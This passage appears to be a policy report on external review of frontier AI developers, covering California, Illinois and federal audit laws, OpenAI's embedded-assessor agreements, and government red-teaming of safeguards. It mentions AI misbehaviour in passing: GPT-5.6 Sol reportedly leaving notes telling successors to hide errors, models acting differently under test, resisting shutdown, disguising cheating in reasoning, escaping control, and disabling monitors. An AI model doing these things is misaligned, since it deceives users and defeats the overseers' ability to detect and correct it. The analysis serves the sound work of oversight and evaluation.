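In September 2026 California passed two more laws, which regulate the reviewers. One of them, SB 813, creates a system for designating independent verification organizations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria. Applicants will have to submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and the agency will have procedures for removing organizations that misrepresent themselves, have conflicts of interest or let their cybersecurity lapse. Companies may pay their verifiers at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

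The law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives developers some reason to volunteer for an audit they expect to pass, but less if it might find problems.

The companion law, AB 1405, covers anyone who sells certain AI audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer a covered audit without registering. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the penalties include removal from the registry.

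From 2029, California will have registered auditors but won't require frontier developers to use them, while Illinois will already require audits. The two laws might work together quite well. An auditor hired to meet the Illinois requirement who also checks compliance with California law would probably have to register in California, so Illinois would get some of the benefit of registration without writing any rules.

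### The FRONTIER Act

The most demanding American proposal is a federal bill, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September it was still waiting for a committee hearing. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped to get a hearing in November and said a combined AI package might be eligible for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

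The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two outside reviews. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would need an annual audit of whether it complies with its own framework. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verification organization to report at least every six months on whether the developer's framework and precautions are adequate.

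A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while a verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate. Suppose a framework promises to spend one afternoon testing each new model for help with biological weapons. A developer that spends the afternoon passes the compliance audit, but the verifier ought to object that an afternoon isn't long enough. The verifier has to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that.

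The reviews still partly overlap, because a verifier's conclusions must also cover whether the developer follows its framework. The bill doesn't prohibit one organization from doing both jobs, in which case the same people would check this twice.

The verifier would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven days to state whether that response is good enough. The public would get a summary and a redacted version within 30 days of the developer receiving the full report.

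The bill is less clear about what happens if the developer's response isn't good enough. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to retain a verifier, refusing access or not reporting, but no specific fine for leaving a problem unfixed, though the regulations might add one. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The bill provides little to enforce fixes for problems short of that. Fathom (2026), which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

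Several provisions affect how much the verifiers' work would be worth:

- The government could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding. This is the legal equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, but the bill doesn't require it to happen at random, or at all.
- A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem, recommended adequate fixes and the developer had ignored them. This rewards careful work, but also rewards recommending every fix the verifier can think of.
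- A verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Most of the pressure to work carefully would therefore have to come from the licence.
- Verifiers could subcontract specialist work. If two of them hired the same biology lab, the developer would have two reports with one blind spot.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Since the companies choose their own reviewers and terms, it adds less to their legal obligations than its title suggests. It may still have had some effect. ITPro reported that OpenAI presented its November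 agreements with four assessors as supporting its commitments under the accord.

The table compares the rules. It includes the FRONTIER Act, which is a proposal, and uses the EU Act's default threshold for systemic risk.

| Rule | Developers covered | Who reviews | What they review | How often | Who gets the report | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models above 10²⁵ operations; the Code covers signatories only | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the AI Office if it chooses | Systemic risks of the model | For each new model; updates at least every six months for the most capable | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
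| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | No compulsory outside review | Developer reports on its own framework, models and incidents | Yearly framework review; quarterly risk summaries | Public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None compulsorily | Designated verifiers; registered auditors | AI risks; controls needed to comply with state law | When a company asks | The company | None for developers; auditors can lose their status | Criteria due by January 2028; registry by January 2029 |
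| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | No compulsory outside review | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | Independent auditor | Compliance | Yearly | Public, with limits; state authorities get risk summaries and incident reports | Civil penalties, set separately for repeat violations | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
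| FRONTIER Act (bill) | "Large" and "very large" developers | Auditor for both; licensed verifier for very large | Compliance; adequacy | Yearly; at least every six months | Public, redacted; Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Up to a year after enactment for audits, later for verifiers |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Auditor or evaluator of the company's choice | Safety controls | Left to the companies | Left to the companies | None | September 2026 |

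### One developer's calendar

Suppose a developer has $800 million in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It has signed the EU's Code and sells its models in Europe, California, New York and Illinois. Each June it releases a new flagship. On the laws already passed, its calendar for 2027 looks roughly like this:

- January: the New York and Illinois duties begin. One published framework can serve all three states, and the company must review it at least once a year. The AI Office gets a framework too, which the company reassesses every 12 months. (Same question: how does the company manage severe risks?)
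- January: the company needs a disclosure statement on file in New York, identifying itself and its owners. (Different question.)
- Every three months: a summary of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models goes to California and New York. Illinois requires regular summaries as well. (Same question three times.)
- June: the company publishes a transparency report for the three states and sends a longer report on the new model to the AI Office. (Mostly the same question.)
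- By June: outside evaluators test the new model under the EU's Code, unless an exception applies. (Different question: are the company's own results right?)
- December: the AI Office gets an updated report on the flagship. (Same question as in June, six months later.)

Everything repeats in 2028, and Illinois adds its audit, which differs from the other reviews in that it checks whether the company does what it claims to do. California should also have its criteria for verifiers ready by then, but the company doesn't have to follow them.

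If Illinois uses the quarterly schedule, the company makes 12 state filings a year about internal use, probably with only four different texts among them. No American state requires an outsider to verify these filings in 2027. The company faces at most one compulsory outside review that year, in Europe, and at most two in 2028. The two are complementary, because the European evaluator tests the model and the Illinois auditor examines the company. So most of the overlap among the four authorities is in paperwork, and the law doesn't guarantee that any question gets a second outside review.

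Incidents produce more actual duplication. Suppose the company discovers at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its agents has escaped its control and disrupted a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The company must report this to New York's office within 72 hours, by noon on Thursday. Illinois has the same deadline and requires the report to go to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). If the incident counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code, the company must also tell the AI Office within five days, by Saturday. California allows 15 days, until 16 March. If patients are still in danger, the company has 24 hours to alert the relevant authorities.

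Five public bodies therefore receive much the same report on three different dates. Once the company has written the first report, the others take little extra work. This is probably the most useful duplication in these laws, because an emergency agency, a financial regulator and a prosecutor may each notice something different, and each can act if the others do nothing.

### When one review can stand in for another

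SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then meets the state's reporting requirement by complying with that rule. The provision covers only incident reports and only federal rules, so a report to the AI Office in Brussels doesn't qualify.

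A broader clause in SB 813 requires the state agency to accept, where practicable, audits and reports prepared for "substantially similar requirements". But since the law doesn't require developers to undergo audits, the clause mainly reduces paperwork for organizations that want to become verifiers. AB 1405 similarly exempts accountants licensed by the California Board of Accountancy from some of the registry's reporting and independence rules under certain conditions, and the Board investigates complaints against them.

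In the EU, the exception for a "similarly safe or safer" model lets a developer rely on an earlier model's review instead of getting a new one. This leaves scarce evaluators free to review models that are actually new. But small increases in risk could add up over successive versions. If each version is 5% riskier than the one before, and everyone regards that as similar, the tenth successor is 63% riskier than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Comparing every version with the last one that outsiders tested would avoid this.

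Developers do not need a substitution rule when they can give the same document to several authorities, as with the three state frameworks. Audits are harder to share because an auditor's conclusion depends on what the auditor was asked to assess. If the FRONTIER Act passed without replacing state law, an audit of whether a company complied with its framework might well satisfy both Illinois and federal requirements. But if a verifier assessed only whether the framework was adequate, Illinois would still not know whether the company had followed it.

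### One federal rule or several authorities

The FRONTIER Act would replace state law on transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets, although the word "new" could be read as sparing existing laws. California might be able to keep its auditor registry, since that imposes duties on auditors rather than developers.

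In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December an executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, which led to threats of lawsuits. The June 2026 draft of the Obernolte–Trahan package limited the ban to three years and added compulsory audits to make it more acceptable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill as introduced kept the audits but set no expiry date for the ban.

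The usual argument for a single standard is that developers shouldn't face a patchwork of state laws. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies on such laws, already see one emerging. The laws are fairly uniform for now because the three states copied much from each other, but they may diverge. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write further rules, and each new state could add requirements, as Illinois did. Having several regulators can also create the common agency problem, in which each regulator's demands are reasonable but conflict with the others'.

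A better argument for this particular bill is that federal verifiers would judge twice a year whether a developer's precautions are good enough, which none of the three state laws requires an outsider to do. If ten states each required their own annual audit, those audits could also occupy many of the available evaluators with the same few companies.

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress hasn't passed anything. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was acting because Washington is "unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office. Policy analysts quoted by Broadband Breakfast fear that a federal law would set a ceiling on protection instead of a minimum. The history of the state laws somewhat supports this concern. Illinois could see what California and New York had done and decided to add audits, and the FRONTIER Act would prevent the next state from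 adding anything in these areas.

Having several authorities also protects against one that won't act. Landau makes this argument for redundancy, and Laffont and Martimort make it for splitting up regulators. It is especially relevant when the federal government wants American companies to win a race with China. In banking, though, state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, especially when the local economy was weak. California has more to lose than most states from a downturn in AI, but it has also sued OpenAI.

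CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it has backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. The endorsement may be sincere, but the company would also get rid of state laws in exchange, so its support isn't strong evidence about whether the federal or state system is safer.

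The bill already contains part of a compromise. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause. Several enforcers would therefore apply one set of rules, and a state could still act if the federal government did nothing. This arrangement wouldn't help if the federal standard were too weak.

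The bill also has a timing problem that would be easy to fix. Suppose it became law on 1 January 2027. It doesn't delay the clause that blocks state laws, so states might have to stop enforcing their incident reporting rules at once, while the Commerce Department would have until 30 June to set up a federal channel for the reports. The first compliance audits would have to begin by January 2028, about when Illinois's would have begun anyway. Verifiers would take longer. If the government licensed the first one on 30 June 2027, very large developers would have until the middle of 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not appear until the end of that year. Delaying each part of the ban on state laws until the matching federal duty started would prevent these gaps.

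### Investigations and the lawsuit

Public authorities can also investigate a specific company or event outside their regular reviews. These investigations are more like the Gujarat regulator's targeted inspections than its random ones.

On 30 September 2026, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The official announced no findings or charges, and FTC investigations often end without either. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack may not be the reason for it. The FTC has general authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, so if a developer publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, the agency could argue that the company has deceived its customers. The same argument might apply to a broken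 promise made under the White House accord, which would give the accord a little more force than it has on its own.

The European Commission usually starts with a request for information, which can require a developer to hand over technical documents, test results and anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance with the AI Act. The Commission must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline, and it can fine a company for false or misleading answers. Receiving a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, so the answers also affect which models the EU examines most closely.

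California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The case is too recent for a court to have tested these allegations. If each of the 80 incidents were a single violation of SB 53, the maximum penalty would be $80 million, which is not a lot for OpenAI, so an order to change its safety practice would probably matter more.

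OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors in the same week as the lawsuit. Negotiating that kind of access takes more than a few days, so the lawsuit is unlikely to have caused the agreements, though general political pressure probably did.

The suit and METR's assessment of OpenAI's monitoring both concern whether the company can keep control of its agents. METR sees what OpenAI has agreed to show it, while California can ask a court to order the company to produce documents and can question its staff under oath. The two reviews may also interfere with each other. An assessor's notes could become evidence in court, so a company that is being sued has good reason to be careful about what it lets assessors write down.

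## What embedded assessors may examine and publish

No law yet requires OpenAI or Anthropic to let outside assessors work inside the company, so the two sides negotiate the terms of each assessment, and those terms determine what an assessor could find. The actual findings will take longer to learn. Transluce, for example, starts its six weeks at OpenAI in early December 2026 and will finish in mid-January 2027 at the earliest.

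### Access like an employee's

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In it he pledged to have independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, and promised outsiders "employee-like access".

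The promise is vaguer than it sounds, because employees of a large company can usually message any colleague and read a lot of internal discussion, but few can open every file. Mother Jones quotes a more useful version that METR proposed in October, under which evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". By that standard, someone studying whether a model can evade its monitors would need access to the monitors' code but not to unrelated files such as payroll records.

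Anthropic named its first evaluator within a week. On 18 September it announced a partnership with Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would evaluate Anthropic's models and "red-team" them (try to make them misbehave). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Together that is at least $400 million a year, while METR's recent fundraising raised commitments of about $71 million in total. Anthropic was also in talks with METR about METR doing part of the evaluation with its own money.

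The Straits Times describes Faculty's tasks and funding but gives no terms for publication or redaction. OpenAI's agreements can be compared much more closely because four assessors entered the company at about the same time.

### Four agreements with one company

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November. The table draws on the OpenAI and Apollo announcements, which the AI newsletter thezvi quotes at length, and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* adds details about Apollo's access, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds details about payment.

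In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. "Post-training" means the stage in which a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a huge body of text.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to subvert their developer's control, and would anyone notice? | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed? (A review of monitoring is under discussion) | Are OpenAI's post-training alignment tests good enough? | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI fix unwanted behaviour? |
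| Length | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks | Unclear |
| Staff | Six people | Unclear | People whom OpenAI has approved | Interpretability researchers |
| Material | Relevant code and training data; training runs with rewards and available reasoning; intermediate checkpoints | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the one run | A handful of models; raw reasoning; selected tests; transcripts; safety documents | "Deep access" to models and systems |
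| Contact with employees | Authorised staff; Apollo can suggest names | Unclear | Researchers who can provide context | Unclear, though OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |
| Right to publish | Two reports | Yes, after redaction | One report, covering released models only | Some findings as the work progresses |
| OpenAI's right to redact | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
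| Payment | Paid | Unpaid, but may accept computing or API credits | Unpaid; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Paid |

Apollo has the most detailed brief. By subversion it means attempts by a model to get round the controls on itself or its successors. This is not a purely hypothetical worry. As UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recounts, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for future versions advising them to hide errors from users. Apollo will assess four claims:

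- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
- Someone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Six people working for four months provide 24 person-months, or six person-months per claim. That is a lot for an outside evaluation, although the third claim alone could cover a very large number of internal tasks.

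METR has access to a narrower range of material but has more freedom in how it uses it. Within the chosen run, it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. Transluce can also use some of its own tools and tests, and it can ask for more access during its work, though OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

This access goes deeper than the usual test of a finished model. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, so a good result can be misleading. Training records help explain such a result. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, gave the example of a test of whether a model resists shutdown. He argued that an outsider needs this kind of access to establish whether the developer trained the model to do well on the test.

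### How far short of the promise

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The other agreements also set limits that an employee studying the same questions probably wouldn't face. Apollo sees only material relevant to the agreed claims, for agreed models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold some of it because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

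Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap, because messages sent around the time of an incident may show that engineers disagreed with the account in the company's formal record.

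OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. Both replies are fair but incomplete, because Altman had set a standard himself in September. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

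Some restrictions on assessors are reasonable. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. An assessor who visits several developers is an obvious risk. This justifies screening assessors and keeping them away from unrelated projects, but it is a weaker reason to deny them messages about the project they came to assess.

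### Who checks what

Three of the four assessors will study training, but not necessarily the same runs. Apollo will ask whether rewards encouraged subversion, METR will search the largest run for misbehaviour, and Goodfire will examine models' internals as runs progress. If the models Apollo has agreed to study came from the run METR searches, the two reviews will partly duplicate each other. If they came from other runs, neither review serves as a check on the other, and a reader of two clean reports could easily think the same model had passed both reviews.

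The assessors' different methods would be valuable on a shared run. Suppose a model has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while it cheats. Someone reading the reasoning might miss this, but METR's experiments could reveal the cheating, and Goodfire might find traces of it inside the model. None of these methods would help with a run left out of every agreement, and OpenAI largely determines which runs are left out.

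Apollo and Transluce could both help show whether tests would expose a deceptive model. Suppose OpenAI's tests are all short conversations, and a model misbehaves only after several hours of work. Transluce could spot the gap by reading the tests, and Apollo could expose it by running a longer one. If Transluce reported the gap and Apollo found a model exploiting it, the two findings together would make a much stronger case for a fix than either would alone.

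OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement on METR's monitoring review and were still discussing its scope in November, so the overlap between Apollo and METR on monitoring is weaker than it first appeared.

Only Apollo assesses subversion during internal use. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face incident as an example, but the agreed first phase covers a single training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. Internal use is arguably where a second reviewer is most needed, because OpenAI's agents caused harm over the summer before any public release.

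None of the four checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. thezvi calls this check the primary function of an evaluator, though finding out whether a model is dangerous seems at least as important. Good results from the four wouldn't show that OpenAI had kept its commitments. Suppose OpenAI promised to complete a certain test before staff could use a new model, then skipped it because the team was behind schedule. Apollo could find no subversion and METR no serious misbehaviour, and the broken promise would go unreported.

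OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a follow-up assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, that would cover how test results affect release decisions. An assessor who can compare a bad result with the decision that followed can see whether the result influenced it. The first compulsory check of this kind will probably be the Illinois compliance audit in 2028.

The programme also largely leaves out misuse by outsiders and theft of the models, because OpenAI chose to begin with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Other external assessments cover some of these risks. The ones OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 examined, among other risks, the model's hacking ability and how well it could plan laboratory work. These complement the embedded assessments, but someone has to combine the results.

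### Who sees all four reports

That would be easier if the assessors could read one another's findings. Under Transluce's terms, its complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms don't give the other three assessors a right to see it. OpenAI has said the committee will have access to full reports and can talk directly to the assessors. The other assessors can read whatever Transluce publishes, but by then its six weeks will be over.

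Keeping the assessors apart at first has advantages. If METR knew that Apollo had already found nothing wrong with a model, it might look less carefully, which is the shirking problem that Sagan described among guards. Two reports also provide stronger evidence when neither assessor knew the other's conclusions. Once both have submitted their findings, secrecy between them has little benefit, and sharing could help Apollo recognise that an odd transcript in METR's report explains one of its own. Each assessor could file a dated report with the committee and then receive the others' reports under the same confidentiality terms.

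For now the committee is best placed to notice when two assessors have found the same fault or contradicted each other. OpenAI has also given it authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed, and assessors can take disputes about access and redaction to it. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so an assessor who appeals to it is asking one part of the organisation to overrule another. It would help if the committee published how often it grants such appeals.

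### Redactions and results that stay inside

All four assessors can publish something, and OpenAI can remove confidential information first. In Apollo's case, OpenAI can also remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo could therefore report that a model had tried to disable its monitoring, while OpenAI removed the transcript it relied on. Readers would have to trust Apollo, because no other researcher could check whether the transcript supported the conclusion.

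OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact Apollo's material simply because it is unfavourable. This is useful but hard to enforce, because the most damaging evidence will often be legitimately confidential too. For example, a record of how a model escaped its monitoring also shows how the monitoring works. Apollo objected to OpenAI's control over the evidence, and thinks researchers should be able to share results with a suitable outside audience even if the developer tries to stop them. A government institute with secure facilities might be such an audience, since it could examine the evidence without publishing it.

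Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results about internal-only models, even though it will have access to at least one. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch nine out of ten cases of deception in released models but only two out of ten in the internal one. Transluce could publish the first figure but give the second only to OpenAI and the committee. It is allowed to say publicly that a restriction meaningfully affected its conclusions, so an honest report would at least contain a warning. But a developer's internal models are often its most capable, and this rule keeps the public from learning about them until it may be too late to act on the information.

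### Attestation

Apollo's terms allow it to publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. The terms treat what Apollo finds in the records differently.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap. If those records are outside its agreed access, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

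Attestation has some merit because engineers misremember things, and a statement the company has formally confirmed is better evidence than an anonymous remark. It also puts the company on record, so a false attestation would be embarrassing and might count as deception under consumer protection law. But OpenAI decides whether to confirm the remarks it would least like to see published, and it also controls access to the records that could confirm them without its help.

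### Disclosing the limits

The best protection in these agreements is the assessors' right to describe the conditions they worked under. Apollo considers this right an essential part of its agreement. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard. This is an improvement on a pilot review that ended in August, in which METR and Redwood had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently.

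Suppose Apollo finds no attempted subversion in internal use, but OpenAI withheld the logs for two of the five months. Without a disclosure that logs were withheld, readers would assume the conclusion covered all five months, when it covers only three.

A refusal may also be slight evidence of a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the missing logs contain something serious, and that OpenAI would withhold serious logs 60% of the time and, for security reasons, harmless ones 30% of the time. Its refusal then raises the chance of a problem to about 18%. If the company refused only when it had something to hide, every refusal would reveal a problem, so it has a reason to withhold some harmless material too.

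### The approved list and three dismissals

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview. If anyone else brings up confidential information relevant to the research, Apollo has to stop the conversation and go through OpenAI. OpenAI says assessors can ask to add people to the list, but an employee presumably still couldn't report a problem to Apollo without the company knowing. Von Arx argues that employees are valuable because they tell assessors what they are missing, but an assessor wouldn't know to request an interview with someone whose concern nobody has mentioned.

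This rule attracts more suspicion because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company told him verbally that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property, and the three researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in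 dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI gives a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It says that an investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the letter described, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources said the allegation was about sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, but that OpenAI said the misconduct went further. The company hasn't said publicly what the three shared or did, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

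Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, which counts against that prediction, though the scope was narrower than METR wanted. Wang was more concerned about the remaining OpenAI staff, who she said would learn that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired.

That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong doesn't know what to avoid, and the safest response is to tell assessors as little as possible. The approved list might help, because it gives some employees explicit permission to talk. It would help more if OpenAI published rules on what employees may say and promised not to punish anyone who followed them. Otherwise, Apollo could have the right to interview an engineer and still learn very little.

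### What counts as independent

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment or other reward should depend on the findings.

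Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Anthropic's Claude models. Faculty might do excellent work, but a report that Claude was unsafe would hurt a product its parent company helps to sell. Anthropic says it is funding the work directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would remove the conflict of interest created by Anthropic's payments, but Accenture would still have a consulting business that involves selling Claude.

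OpenAI pays Apollo, but Apollo could still meet the letter's conditions, which allow a fee as long as it doesn't depend on the findings. Goodfire is a harder case because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The newsletter also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal shows some independence, but the price also shows how much a developer might one day offer an assessor it likes. Goodfire's help with fixing models could be very valuable, but it should probably count more as outside help than as outside review.

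METR and Transluce look the most financially independent because neither takes payment for its assessments. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's three conditions don't cover personal ties, which would be especially relevant if METR worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, since it might be more lenient with one than the other.

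An assessor that refuses payment can still depend on the developer for future access. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027 and a larger programme after that, and OpenAI decides whether to grant them. An agreement that guaranteed the next visit before the first report came out would remove much of the pressure this puts on the assessor.

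## What developers changed after outside reviews

Completed reviews give some idea of how developers respond to findings, at least when they choose to talk about it. The clearest case is from the summer of 2025, when CAISI found two security faults in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Under some circumstances, the faults could have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the faults within one business day.

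OpenAI almost certainly made such a fast and specific fix in response to CAISI's report. Without the report, OpenAI might have found the faults later, or a criminal might have found them first. CAISI initially thought the faults were useless to an attacker and changed its mind only after more analysis, so a hurried reviewer could easily have recorded them as harmless.

### Two governments' testers

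UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing its policy enforcement, and to others by training its filters further.

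After each round of fixes, the testers attacked the safeguards again, so the people who found the faults also checked at least some of the repairs, which is unusual. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger as a result, and that by the end anyone developing a general way around them would probably have set off enough warnings to get banned. The testers also had help that a real attacker wouldn't have, so we can't assume that each of the dozen faults they found would have led to a disaster.

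The two institutes examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent for different dangers, but they duplicated each other's work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both tested several versions of the same safeguard, a set of filters that detect attempts to get harmful material out of a model, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of weaknesses. Anthropic patched some of them, and in one case it restructured the safeguard to deal with a whole class of attacks.

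Anthropic credits the findings to "government red-teamers" collectively, so this otherwise ideal case can't show how much a second reviewer adds. If each institute reported ten faults, for example, the second could have added one new fault or ten, depending on how many both had found. Anthropic could publish the number of shared findings without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

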